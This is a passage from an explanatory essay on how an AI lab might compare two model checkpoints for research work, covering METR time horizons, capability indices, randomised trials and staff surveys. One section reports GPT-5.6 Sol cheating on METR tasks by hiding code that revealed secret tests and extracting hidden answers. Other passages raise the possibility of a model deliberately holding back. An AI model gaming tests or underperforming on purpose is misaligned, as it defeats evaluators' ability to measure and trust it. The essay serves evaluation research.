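METR converts these results into an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a model and human researchers would achieve the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget, the model is cheaper. People seem to need about 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, though METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain. The models' horizons ran from $0 to $3,300. The measure is useful to a lab with scarce chips because it includes the cost of the computing power used in a model's experiments. Launching many speculative runs would therefore count against a checkpoint on this measure, but not on Anthropic's speedup score. The test separates models only coarsely. It distinguishes GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, but the gap of half a percentage point between the two best models is weak evidence of a real difference, because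 noise alone had produced apparent gains for two others.

### Choosing the next step

In both speed tests, the model is given a goal. Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement, using records of its researchers working with Claude between January and March 2026 on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the human had proposed the better step.

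The judge preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the human's next move 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so these figures don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. On a second set of 127 moments, when the human's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

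The two results allow a rough estimate for ordinary work. If a share *f* of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong, and if the 20% applies to Mythos Preview, the model's suggestion would be better in a share

$$0.64f + 0.20(1-f)$$

of cases. If one decision in ten is a detour, that comes to 24%. The model would draw level with the human only if about two-thirds of the decisions were detours. Real decisions include plenty that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, so the estimate is crude, but it shows how much the 64% owes to the selection.

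The selection matters less when comparing models, since they all faced the same 129 moments. The 13-point gap between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview is about twice its standard error if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, so it is probably real. The sample is too small to rank two checkpoints three points apart. A lab could also choose the wrong kind of model, because a checkpoint that always proposes something different from the obvious next step could do well on the detours and badly on the strong moments. The lab would therefore need to compare A and B on both sets.

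The judge compares a human's direction that is known to have failed with a model's suggestion that nobody carried out, and which might have failed too. The judge is also a Claude model judging other Claude models. The second set is somewhat reassuring because it shows that the judge does not always favour the models.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a longer research test in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measures how much of the gap is closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written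 the scoring rule, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. With only 3% of the gap left, this problem can't do much to separate the next generation of models.

### What the system cards report

Developers publish a system card with most major models, describing how they tested the model. Anthropic's cards once relied on a fixed group of research tasks. The card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, lists a hard subset of SWE-bench, two internal suites of AI research tasks and a survey of staff. The first suite has six tasks: writing fast programs for AI chips, forecasting time series, solving a text-based reinforcement learning problem, training a language model, teaching a four-legged robot to move, and building a compiler for a new programming language. Such tasks suit automatic scoring because they can be measured by running time, forecasting error or the share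 of tests passed.

By July 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz had complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy tests were "fully saturated" and that Anthropic was relying on impressions. Anthropic's published comparisons have become broader too. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Two months later, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the new model's AI research abilities at or slightly above those of Claude Mythos 5.1, but far from enough to replace Anthropic's scientists and engineers. That may be enough detail to decide whether a model needs stricter safeguards, but a research team deciding whether to switch from Mythos 5.1 to Opus 5.5 would want to know what "slightly above" means for its own work.

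OpenAI has built tests from its own work, which is one way to get material that is not on the internet. Its system cards from 2025 describe a test based on pull requests, the code changes its employees proposed. The agent receives the code from before the change and a description of what to do, and hidden tests check the result. A second test uses 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, and the model must find the cause of each. Both tests resemble the choice between A and B more closely than a Kaggle competition does, provided the company keeps the original solutions out of its training data.

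PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues published at OpenAI in 2025, is similar to CORE-Bench but harder. The agent receives a machine-learning paper without its code and must write a program from scratch that reproduces the main results. The designers worked with each paper's authors to divide the work of replicating 20 papers into 8,316 small requirements, and a model judges how many the agent has met. An agent can earn credit for a correct dataset even if the final experiment fails, which helps to separate models that would both score zero on an all-or-nothing test. At release, the best agent scored 21%. Chan and colleagues at GovAI think rising scores on such benchmarks indicate at least some progress towards automating AI research, but they consider it unclear how directly higher scores translate into productivity.

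System cards are awkward to use for comparing models across releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones launched, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" is not quite a fixed point of reference. The card also describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. A lab that can replay so many real tasks with two models could presumably compare their success rates in the same way. Astra models had to pass an alignment evaluation and go through a period of restricted use before most staff could use them as coding agents.

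Google DeepMind published a 217-page safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz found many scores that he had no way to interpret, and accused the company of switching its comparison model between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro so that Argon always won. His clearest example concerns flattery rather than AI research, but switching the comparison model would make any ranking unreliable.

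Outsiders have produced tests that leave models more room to improve. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes 25 machine-learning research challenges in which an agent has 12 hours and access to powerful GPUs, and must devise its own experiments and evaluation metrics. All five models tested fell below the target. Low scores here are informative because MLE-bench does not test the choice of metric, which is part of research. But since all five models missed the target, that result alone does not rank them.

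### Many benchmarks on one scale

Models often rank differently on different tests. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports Anthropic's own figures, in which Claude Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 by 69.9% to 62.3% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2 but lost to Gemini 4 Carbon by 51.4% to 53.9% on AutomationBench. One response is to combine many tests into a single score, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does for public benchmarks. Anthropic keeps an internal version.

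The method, item response theory, was first used to compare people who had sat different exams. It gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score *s* is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the table of scores. Missing scores don't affect the fit much as long as enough models have been tested on the same benchmarks.

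Suppose the program has already settled on *α* = 0.1 for two benchmarks, an easy one with a difficulty of 120 and a hard one with a difficulty of 155. Checkpoint A has taken only the easy one and B only the hard one. Turning the formula round gives each model's ability:

$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

| | Score | Ability | Ability if the score were one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
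| A on the easy benchmark | 95% | 149.4 | 151.8 |
| B on the hard benchmark | 50% | 155.0 | 155.4 |
| A, had it scored 98% on the easy benchmark | 98% | 158.9 | 166.0 |

B ranks higher than A, although its score is much lower and the two have no test in common. But A would rank higher if it scored three more points on the easy benchmark. One lucky answer or one faulty answer key moves the estimate by several points when a model scores near the top of a benchmark, but hardly changes it when the model scores near the middle. Item response theory therefore cannot make up for a collection of tests that have all become too easy.

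*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's method, describes an internal index covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Most of those benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left large error bars on its score. Different reasonable selections of benchmarks could also make the model look better or worse. Because few tests link the internal data to Epoch AI's, an internal score can't be compared directly with a public one.

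Anthropic uses the index mainly to see whether progress is speeding up. It fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen model and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. With the break at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28, but the second line covers such a short period that its slope depends largely on Mythos Preview's uncertain score.

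METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the same kind of index. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably explained most of the increase. Adding unreleased internal models raised the index-based estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In September, Anthropic had said that its measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI, which is compatible with METR's finding because AI accounts for only part of the doubling METR found. Readers can't check much of METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

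A single scale also hides differences between fields that matter when choosing a research assistant. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including software engineering and AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they describe it as bad at software engineering. A lab that wanted help with its training code might do better with a lower-ranked model.

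### Time horizons and the problem of cheating

A time horizon puts a model's ability in hours instead of index points. METR gives a model more than 100 software tasks, records how long each takes a skilled person, and fits a curve to the model's success rate. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, describes it as a logistic curve, which has the same shape as the one in item response theory, with the length of the task in the role of difficulty. If *t* is the time a person needs, the chance of success is

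$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \log_2(H/t)}}$$

where *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *H* the chance is 50%, so *H* is the 50% time horizon.

To locate *H*, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. According to METR's progress report for February 2026, the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. As a result, the estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) shows in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. For Mythos Preview, METR reported only that *H* was "at least" 16 hours. Time horizons therefore saturate too, but the sign is a very wide confidence interval rather than scores near 100%.

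METR has so few long tasks that how it marks each attempt matters a great deal. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some attempts, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

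An invented example shows how such attempts change the horizon. Ten attempts at ten-hour tasks produce four honest successes, two failures and four cases of cheating. The table uses *β* = 0.7 and lists the results beside METR's estimates for Sol.

| How cheating counts | Success rate in the example | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate for Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 40% | 7 hours | 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) |
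| Not at all | 67% | 20 hours | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As success | 80% | 39 hours | Over 270 hours |

Sol's range was wider than the one in the example, partly because discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

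Sol's rank also depends on how cheating is scored. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours Sol was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. METR usually counts cheating as failure, and a lab choosing a model for its researchers has good reason to do the same, since a rigged result is useless and takes time to detect. But a checkpoint that gets an 11-hour horizon under this rule may be unable to do longer tasks, or it may be able to do them honestly but have cheated instead. METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the lab could repeat the test with clearer rules to see which explanation holds.

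Even if a model isn't holding back, its time horizon may not predict how well it does a lab's own work. Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic because they are scored automatically, they involve no other people or agents, and few mistakes on them have serious consequences. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizons greatly overstate what models manage on real research, and OpenAI's agents did complete only 46% of its logged two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. Overstating both models' horizons equally would not change the ranking of A and B, but the ranking would change if one of them coped much better with unclear instructions.

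### Letting researchers judge the result

A lab could also have people, rather than a scoring program, make the final judgement. It could give each checkpoint the question behind one of the lab's unpublished papers, let it work through to a result, and ask the researchers who wrote the paper whether they would accept that result. Anthropic considers its own models as good as skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but much weaker at choosing goals. This kind of test might expose that weakness, which a test that only requires the agent to raise a score would miss.

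A handful of papers would be a tiny sample, though, and authors may judge work harshly when it answers their question differently than they did. The test could also be too hard, which is the opposite of CORE-Bench's fault. If the authors rejected every model's work, the lab still wouldn't know which model to use. It could learn more by asking them which of two rejected attempts they would rather continue from, and how many days of work that attempt would save them.

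## What would a fair trial of two models on real research look like?

Authors can judge a finished piece of work, but they can't tell from it how much of a researcher's time it took. To measure that, the lab has to put checkpoints A and B into ordinary use and randomly assign each piece of work to one of them. If researchers chose the model, they would probably give the hard problems to the one they trusted more, which would make it look slow. Random assignment spreads hard and easy work evenly between the two, apart from chance differences.

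### Setting up the comparison

Before the lab randomly assigns each task to model A or B, the researchers list the tasks they plan to do and estimate how long each will take. A researcher who already knew that a task would go to B might split it into easy pieces or drop the awkward part. If A happens to get the longer tasks, the lab can use the estimates to adjust for that.

The lab then decides what the coin flip applies to.

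| Unit that gets a random model | In its favour | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Many comparisons in a short time | Long tasks span several sessions, so both models work on them |
| Task | Every researcher uses both models | Work done with one model affects later tasks |
| Person | Keeps the two models' work apart | Some researchers are much faster than others |
| Week | The whole team shares one model's effects | There are few weeks, and one may contain a deadline |

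Tasks are usually the sensible choice, since each researcher then serves as their own comparison.

The lab can hide which checkpoint a researcher has by giving both the same name and interface. Otherwise, someone who has heard that B is the newest model may write more careful prompts for it and forgive more of its mistakes. Researchers may still recognise a model by its style, so the lab should ask them at the end to guess which one they had. If they are right much more than half the time, the disguise failed. The people who review the results shouldn't know which model was used either. But the lab shouldn't slow down a faster model to disguise it, because speed is part of what the lab is comparing.

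Lines of code are easy to count but make a poor outcome. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out what that means for their research. If code output grows by a factor *M*, and coding took up a share *β* of researchers' time before AI, a standard economic formula gives the uplift as

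$$U = M^{\beta}$$

With *β* at one half, eight times the code means 2.8 times the research output, assuming that AI helps only with code and that a line is worth as much as it used to be. But in METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as wordy, a central estimate that Kwa calls "sketchy", the formula gives only about 2.1 times the output. Some of his colleagues disagree with the assumptions. In an A/B comparison, a checkpoint that writes wordier code could score higher on lines of code without helping anyone get more done.

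A better outcome is the hours a researcher spends on a listed task until a reviewer accepts the result, including corrections after the review. Each task should count towards the model assigned to it, even if the researcher gave up and switched to the other one. Otherwise a model's worst failures would disappear from its record. Hours are getting harder to count, though. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and somebody who switches between several agents can't easily say how long any one task took. The lab could instead give each researcher one checkpoint for a whole day and count the listed tasks they finish that a reviewer accepts.

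The ranking can also depend on how long the lab waits. Suppose tasks take an average of 4 hours with A and 4.5 with B. Over the next six weeks, a fifth of A's results need four more hours of repairs each, but only a twentieth of B's do. A's average rises to 4.8 hours and B's to 4.7, putting B ahead. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 only two months apart, so if a lab waits too long, both models will be obsolete by the time it knows which was better. The lab could make a provisional choice after two weeks and keep recording which model's work needs repair.

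### When one model affects the other's results

The two halves of a trial are called arms, and spillover is any effect that work in one arm has on results in the other. If model A writes a good data-loading tool and a researcher later uses it with model B, some of A's work counts toward B's results. Sharing code like this usually makes the two models look more alike than they are.

A shared queue for chips can distort the comparison even more. Suppose, as before, that a project without AI takes 60 days of hands-on work and 40 days of waiting for chips. Model A cuts the hands-on work to 51.5 days and model B cuts it to 41.3, but B's speculative experiments would lengthen the wait to 60 days if everyone used B. In a trial that splits the work equally between the models, everyone waits 50 days, whichever model they use.

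| Length of a 100-day project | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|
| In the trial, sharing one queue | 101.5 days | 91.3 days |
| If the whole lab uses one model | 91.5 days | 101.3 days |

The lab would see a ten-day advantage for B, adopt it, and lose ten days on every project. It could avoid this mistake by having everyone alternate between the models weekly, or by giving each arm its own chips. But experiments launched in one of B's weeks may still be running in one of A's, and separate teams may differ in ability.

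Researchers' experience with their current model can also bias the trial. They have spent months learning what that model gets wrong, so the checkpoint that behaves more like that model starts with an advantage. A practice period helps, as does checking whether the gap between the two checkpoints narrows during the trial.

A list written in advance also does not entirely prevent people from choosing tasks to suit a model, because researchers tend to list work that their present model can help with. If B could do something no earlier model could, such as diagnosing a failure that spans several systems, that task might never be listed. Drawing tasks at random from the team's project plan, including work that nobody would normally delegate, would give B a chance to show that ability.

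### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known randomised trial on real software work compared working with AI to working without it, using tools that are now old. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 open-source developers. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects contained 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to fix bugs and add features they wanted to work on anyway.

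Each developer listed tasks, broke up any that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long they worked on each task before and after review. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

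METR measured the effect as

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

so a negative number means that AI saved time. The table applies the percentages to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Change in time | The 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
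| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, which is more than the measured slowdown, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder according to the developers' own forecasts, and METR's analysis corrected for that.

Recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. METR considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five: the developers expected too much of AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody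 had written down. Inexperience with Cursor is a less convincing explanation. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the rest, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew roughly which tasks would be long. But they were wrong about how AI affected those times. One likely reason is that a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and so never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

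People can also underestimate the gain. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Freelancers who used it wrote a small standard program 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. A lab therefore can't correct its researchers' estimates by subtracting a standard amount for optimism.

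The slowdown is weak evidence about present tools. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that it might not apply to new projects, unfamiliar code or better models. But it is the clearest demonstration that skilled people can use a tool for weeks and be wrong about whether it helps them.

### Trials inside large developers

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that Google ran in the summer of 2024, in which 96 of its software engineers worked either with or without three AI features. One feature completed code as they typed, one adjusted code they had pasted in, and one wrote code from a plain-language request. Everyone had to add a message-logging service to ten existing files, and finished when all the tests passed.

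In Google's trial, the engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and those without took 114. After adjusting for seniority and daily coding hours, the researchers estimated that AI cut the time by 21%, but the confidence interval ran from a 40% cut to a 3% increase. The trial shows why randomising by person is difficult. Individual times on the same task ranged from 4 to 271 minutes, so a difference between the groups could easily come from who happened to be in each.

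Giving everyone the same task prevents some people from getting easier tasks by chance, but it also removes most of what makes real work unpredictable. Paradis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and that they were evaluating their own company's tools. They suggest larger A/B tests or field experiments to find out which engineers benefit most.

According to Paradis and colleagues, Cui and colleagues pooled three field experiments with 4,867 developers, some of whom had access to Copilot in their daily work, and found that those using it submitted 26% more pull requests. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) gives separate ranges for two of the companies: access raised weekly pull requests by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5–8.7% at Accenture, a consulting firm. The samples are far larger than METR's, but pull requests are a weaker outcome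 measure because a developer can split one change into two without doing more work.

These trials all measured ordinary software engineering. None measured AI research, and none compared two models.

### Why METR couldn't simply repeat its trial

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and the new recruits' time by 4% (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR thought AI was probably helping more than it had in early 2025, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

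Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks that way. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

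Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 70% on the other three, cutting the total from 20 hours to 14.4, a saving of 28%. If the developer leaves those three tasks out of the trial, it finds a saving of only 10%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for missing tasks and developers. This raises the overall speed-up from 6% to 20%, but the adjustments use deliberately high values.

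Other problems were harder to correct. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others said the quality of their work varied depending on whether they could use AI. Some also said they did something unrelated while an agent was running and then couldn't tell how long the original task had taken.

METR responded by looking for other designs. Shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, might persuade more people to accept the rules. Fixed tasks, as in Google's trial, would prevent developers from holding back tasks. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing would also solve that problem. However, it would deter more of the developers who rely on AI and be less likely to detect a real effect. METR also planned to use surveys, records of ordinary work and further tests of agents.

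METR has already tried an easier substitute for a randomised trial. In a separate analysis, it used a model to read 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI (METR, 2026). The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which the analysis treats as a soft upper limit on the true uplift. METR does not appear to have published a later randomised trial, and Kwa, writing at the end of the second quarter of 2026, says that developers' preference for AI ruled one out.

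### Why two models are easier to compare

Giving both arms AI would remove most of METR's difficulties. Nobody would have to give up their agents, so researchers would have little reason to stay away or withhold their best tasks. The lab could also hide which model each person had, whereas people always know when they have no AI. Time spent on other work while an agent runs would still make the measurements less precise, but in both arms. But the difference between two checkpoints is likely to be much smaller than the difference between having AI and not having it, so the lab would need more tasks to detect it.

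A trial could also give the lab its first hint that a model was holding back. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies use randomised trials to compare how far AI has automated safety and capability research. If B kept up with A on safety work but fell behind on equally hard capability work, the lab would have reason to investigate. But if both checkpoints held back equally, the trial would show no difference between them.

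Long projects are much harder to test than tasks of a few hours. Suppose B is slower than A at most tasks, but in the second week of a three-month project it points out that the planned experiment can't answer the question. A task-level trial would record the slow tasks but not the ten weeks B saved. To measure that saving, the lab would have to assign whole projects to each model, but it has few projects and no two are alike. The same team can't do a project once with each model, because it would know the answer by the second attempt. By the time enough projects had finished, the lab would have replaced both models several times.

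### What labs have published

No frontier lab appears to have published an A/B comparison of candidate models on its own research, though some may have run one. Labs control the software their staff use to access models, so assigning checkpoints at random should be technically simple. Getting researchers to list tasks and record their time is more of a burden, and Chan and colleagues say randomised trials take significantly more effort than test tasks or surveys.

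The closest documented practice at a lab is probably OpenAI's simulation with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, described earlier, but OpenAI reported how often each model misbehaved, not how much time it would have saved. OpenAI has also published changes in its researchers' output over time. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as use of its coding agents grew. But the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, and newer models had replaced older ones, so the increase can't be credited to any one model.

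Outside the labs, the *Claude Code EAP Report* compares Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 on 2,837 tasks from one user's ordinary sessions. This was not a controlled experiment, so the two models may have had quite different work. Opus 4.6 also helped write most of the analysis scripts. A lab that let a candidate model do the same in its own trial would have to check those scripts as carefully as the research.

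## Can researchers judge how much a model speeds them up?

A trial of two checkpoints takes weeks, but a lab can ask its researchers how much a model helps them and have answers within days. Labs usually ask for a multiplier, meaning how much more a researcher gets done with the model than they would without it. To answer, the researcher has to recall the past few weeks and imagine the same weeks without AI. Records can help them recall what they did, but nobody can check their guess about what they would have done without AI.

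### One week, four answers

The multiplier also depends on what researchers are asked to count. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, and the queue for chips allows ten experiments in that time. Without AI, each experiment takes four hours of work, which fills the week. Each took two and a half hours with the previous model and takes two with the new one. With the new model, the researcher spends the other 20 hours on 40 small jobs, such as building a dashboard or tidying old scripts. Each of these takes half an hour with the model, would have taken three hours by hand, and is worth about a tenth of an experiment.

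| Question | Calculation | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster do you do the same tasks? | 4 ÷ 2 hours | 2x |
| How long would all of this week's work have taken without AI? | 160 ÷ 40 hours | 4x |
| How much more was the week's work worth? | 14 ÷ 10 experiments | 1.4x |
| How much faster are you than with the previous model? | 2.5 ÷ 2 hours | 1.25x |

Only the last question compares two models. A lab could also get 1.25 by dividing one model's speedup over no AI (2) by the other's (1.6), but only if the same person imagines the same AI-free week both times.

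Small jobs like these make up a real share of the work. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50%. They also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work, or about 16% of all their work, would not have happened otherwise. If the 50% includes this extra work, their output of everything else rose by only about 26%.

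Answers also varied widely around the average. While 14% of respondents said that Claude had more than doubled their productivity, some reported spending much longer on tasks when they used it. These respondents generally said they had to clean up its code or work to understand code they hadn't written. For most kinds of task, respondents reported a small saving in time and a larger increase in output, so a survey of time savings alone would have found a smaller benefit.

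Anthropic acknowledges several weaknesses in this study. About half of the respondents answered a notice on the company's chat system, and the rest were among 207 people who received a direct message. People with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to reply. The survey was not anonymous, so employees may have exaggerated the benefits of their own company's product. Respondents also relied on memory when they said that, a year earlier, Claude had raised their productivity by 20%.

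### The 4x estimate

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much as they would have without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That last condition is meant to exclude extra work, so the researcher in the example should answer 2x. But someone who counts everything they finished that week might answer 4x.

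Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower but didn't estimate by how much. It thought many respondents might not have considered their own biases or the details of the definition, and it cited METR's evidence that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. It still found the overall claim plausible, because it believed a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

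The system card for Mythos Preview had also given a figure of 4x, which Anthropic said was consistent with its own experience of the model. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, discusses what this means. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if its technical employees could all work four times as many hours. In the example, the 4x answer is true in that sense only if building dashboards and tidying scripts would be the best use the researcher could make of 120 more hours a week.

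In the first section's example, even a true 4x uplift would make the whole project only 1.8 times as fast, because of the time spent waiting for chips.

### Sixteen people and a safety threshold

Anthropic has also used a survey to help decide whether a model is dangerous. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

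Their estimates of productivity uplift ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%, according to the Opus 4.6 system card as quoted by lifearchitect (2026) in *The Memo*. In multipliers, that is a range of 1.3x to 8x, a mean of about 2.5x and a median of 2x. With so few people, removing a single answer of 700% would lower the mean to 115%.

The more important question for the risk assessment was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Anthropic had asked METR for an outside review and showed it the survey questions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects in particular to the answer choices. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a researcher who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one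 who thought it was 45%. If a lab used these choices to compare models, two checkpoints could look equal even if its staff thought one was far closer to replacing a colleague.

METR also thought the wording might encourage people to understate what the model could do. Anthropic had called the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is one of the levels in the company's system of increasingly strict safeguards) and told staff at the start that it was a main input to the decision about that level. The table with the crucial question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Employees who wanted to please the company had a reason to give low numbers, the opposite of their incentive in the productivity surveys.

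Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If some of the others had misread the question in the opposite direction, their mistakes remained in the results.

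One of those five never directly answered the question. Anthropic still reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. As METR (2026) writes in its summary, this "miscounts one missing response to a question as a negative response". It would have been accurate to report that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

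METR considered the sample size, the framing and the follow-up conversations minor problems. The significant problems, in its view, were that the answers were coarse and that people may not be able to judge AI's effect on their work accurately. It also objected to the conclusion Anthropic drew from the survey. Progress could speed up dramatically if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, but a survey about full replacement would miss this because no researcher would have been fully replaced.

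METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to show this. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It relied substantially on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review, but made no redactions.

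METR also prepared an updated review that took into account two corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would make clear that one respondent had not directly answered, and would use the survey's word, "modest", for the scaffold improvements. These corrections would make the report more accurate, but they would not make the survey more informative.

### From one model's survey to a ranking

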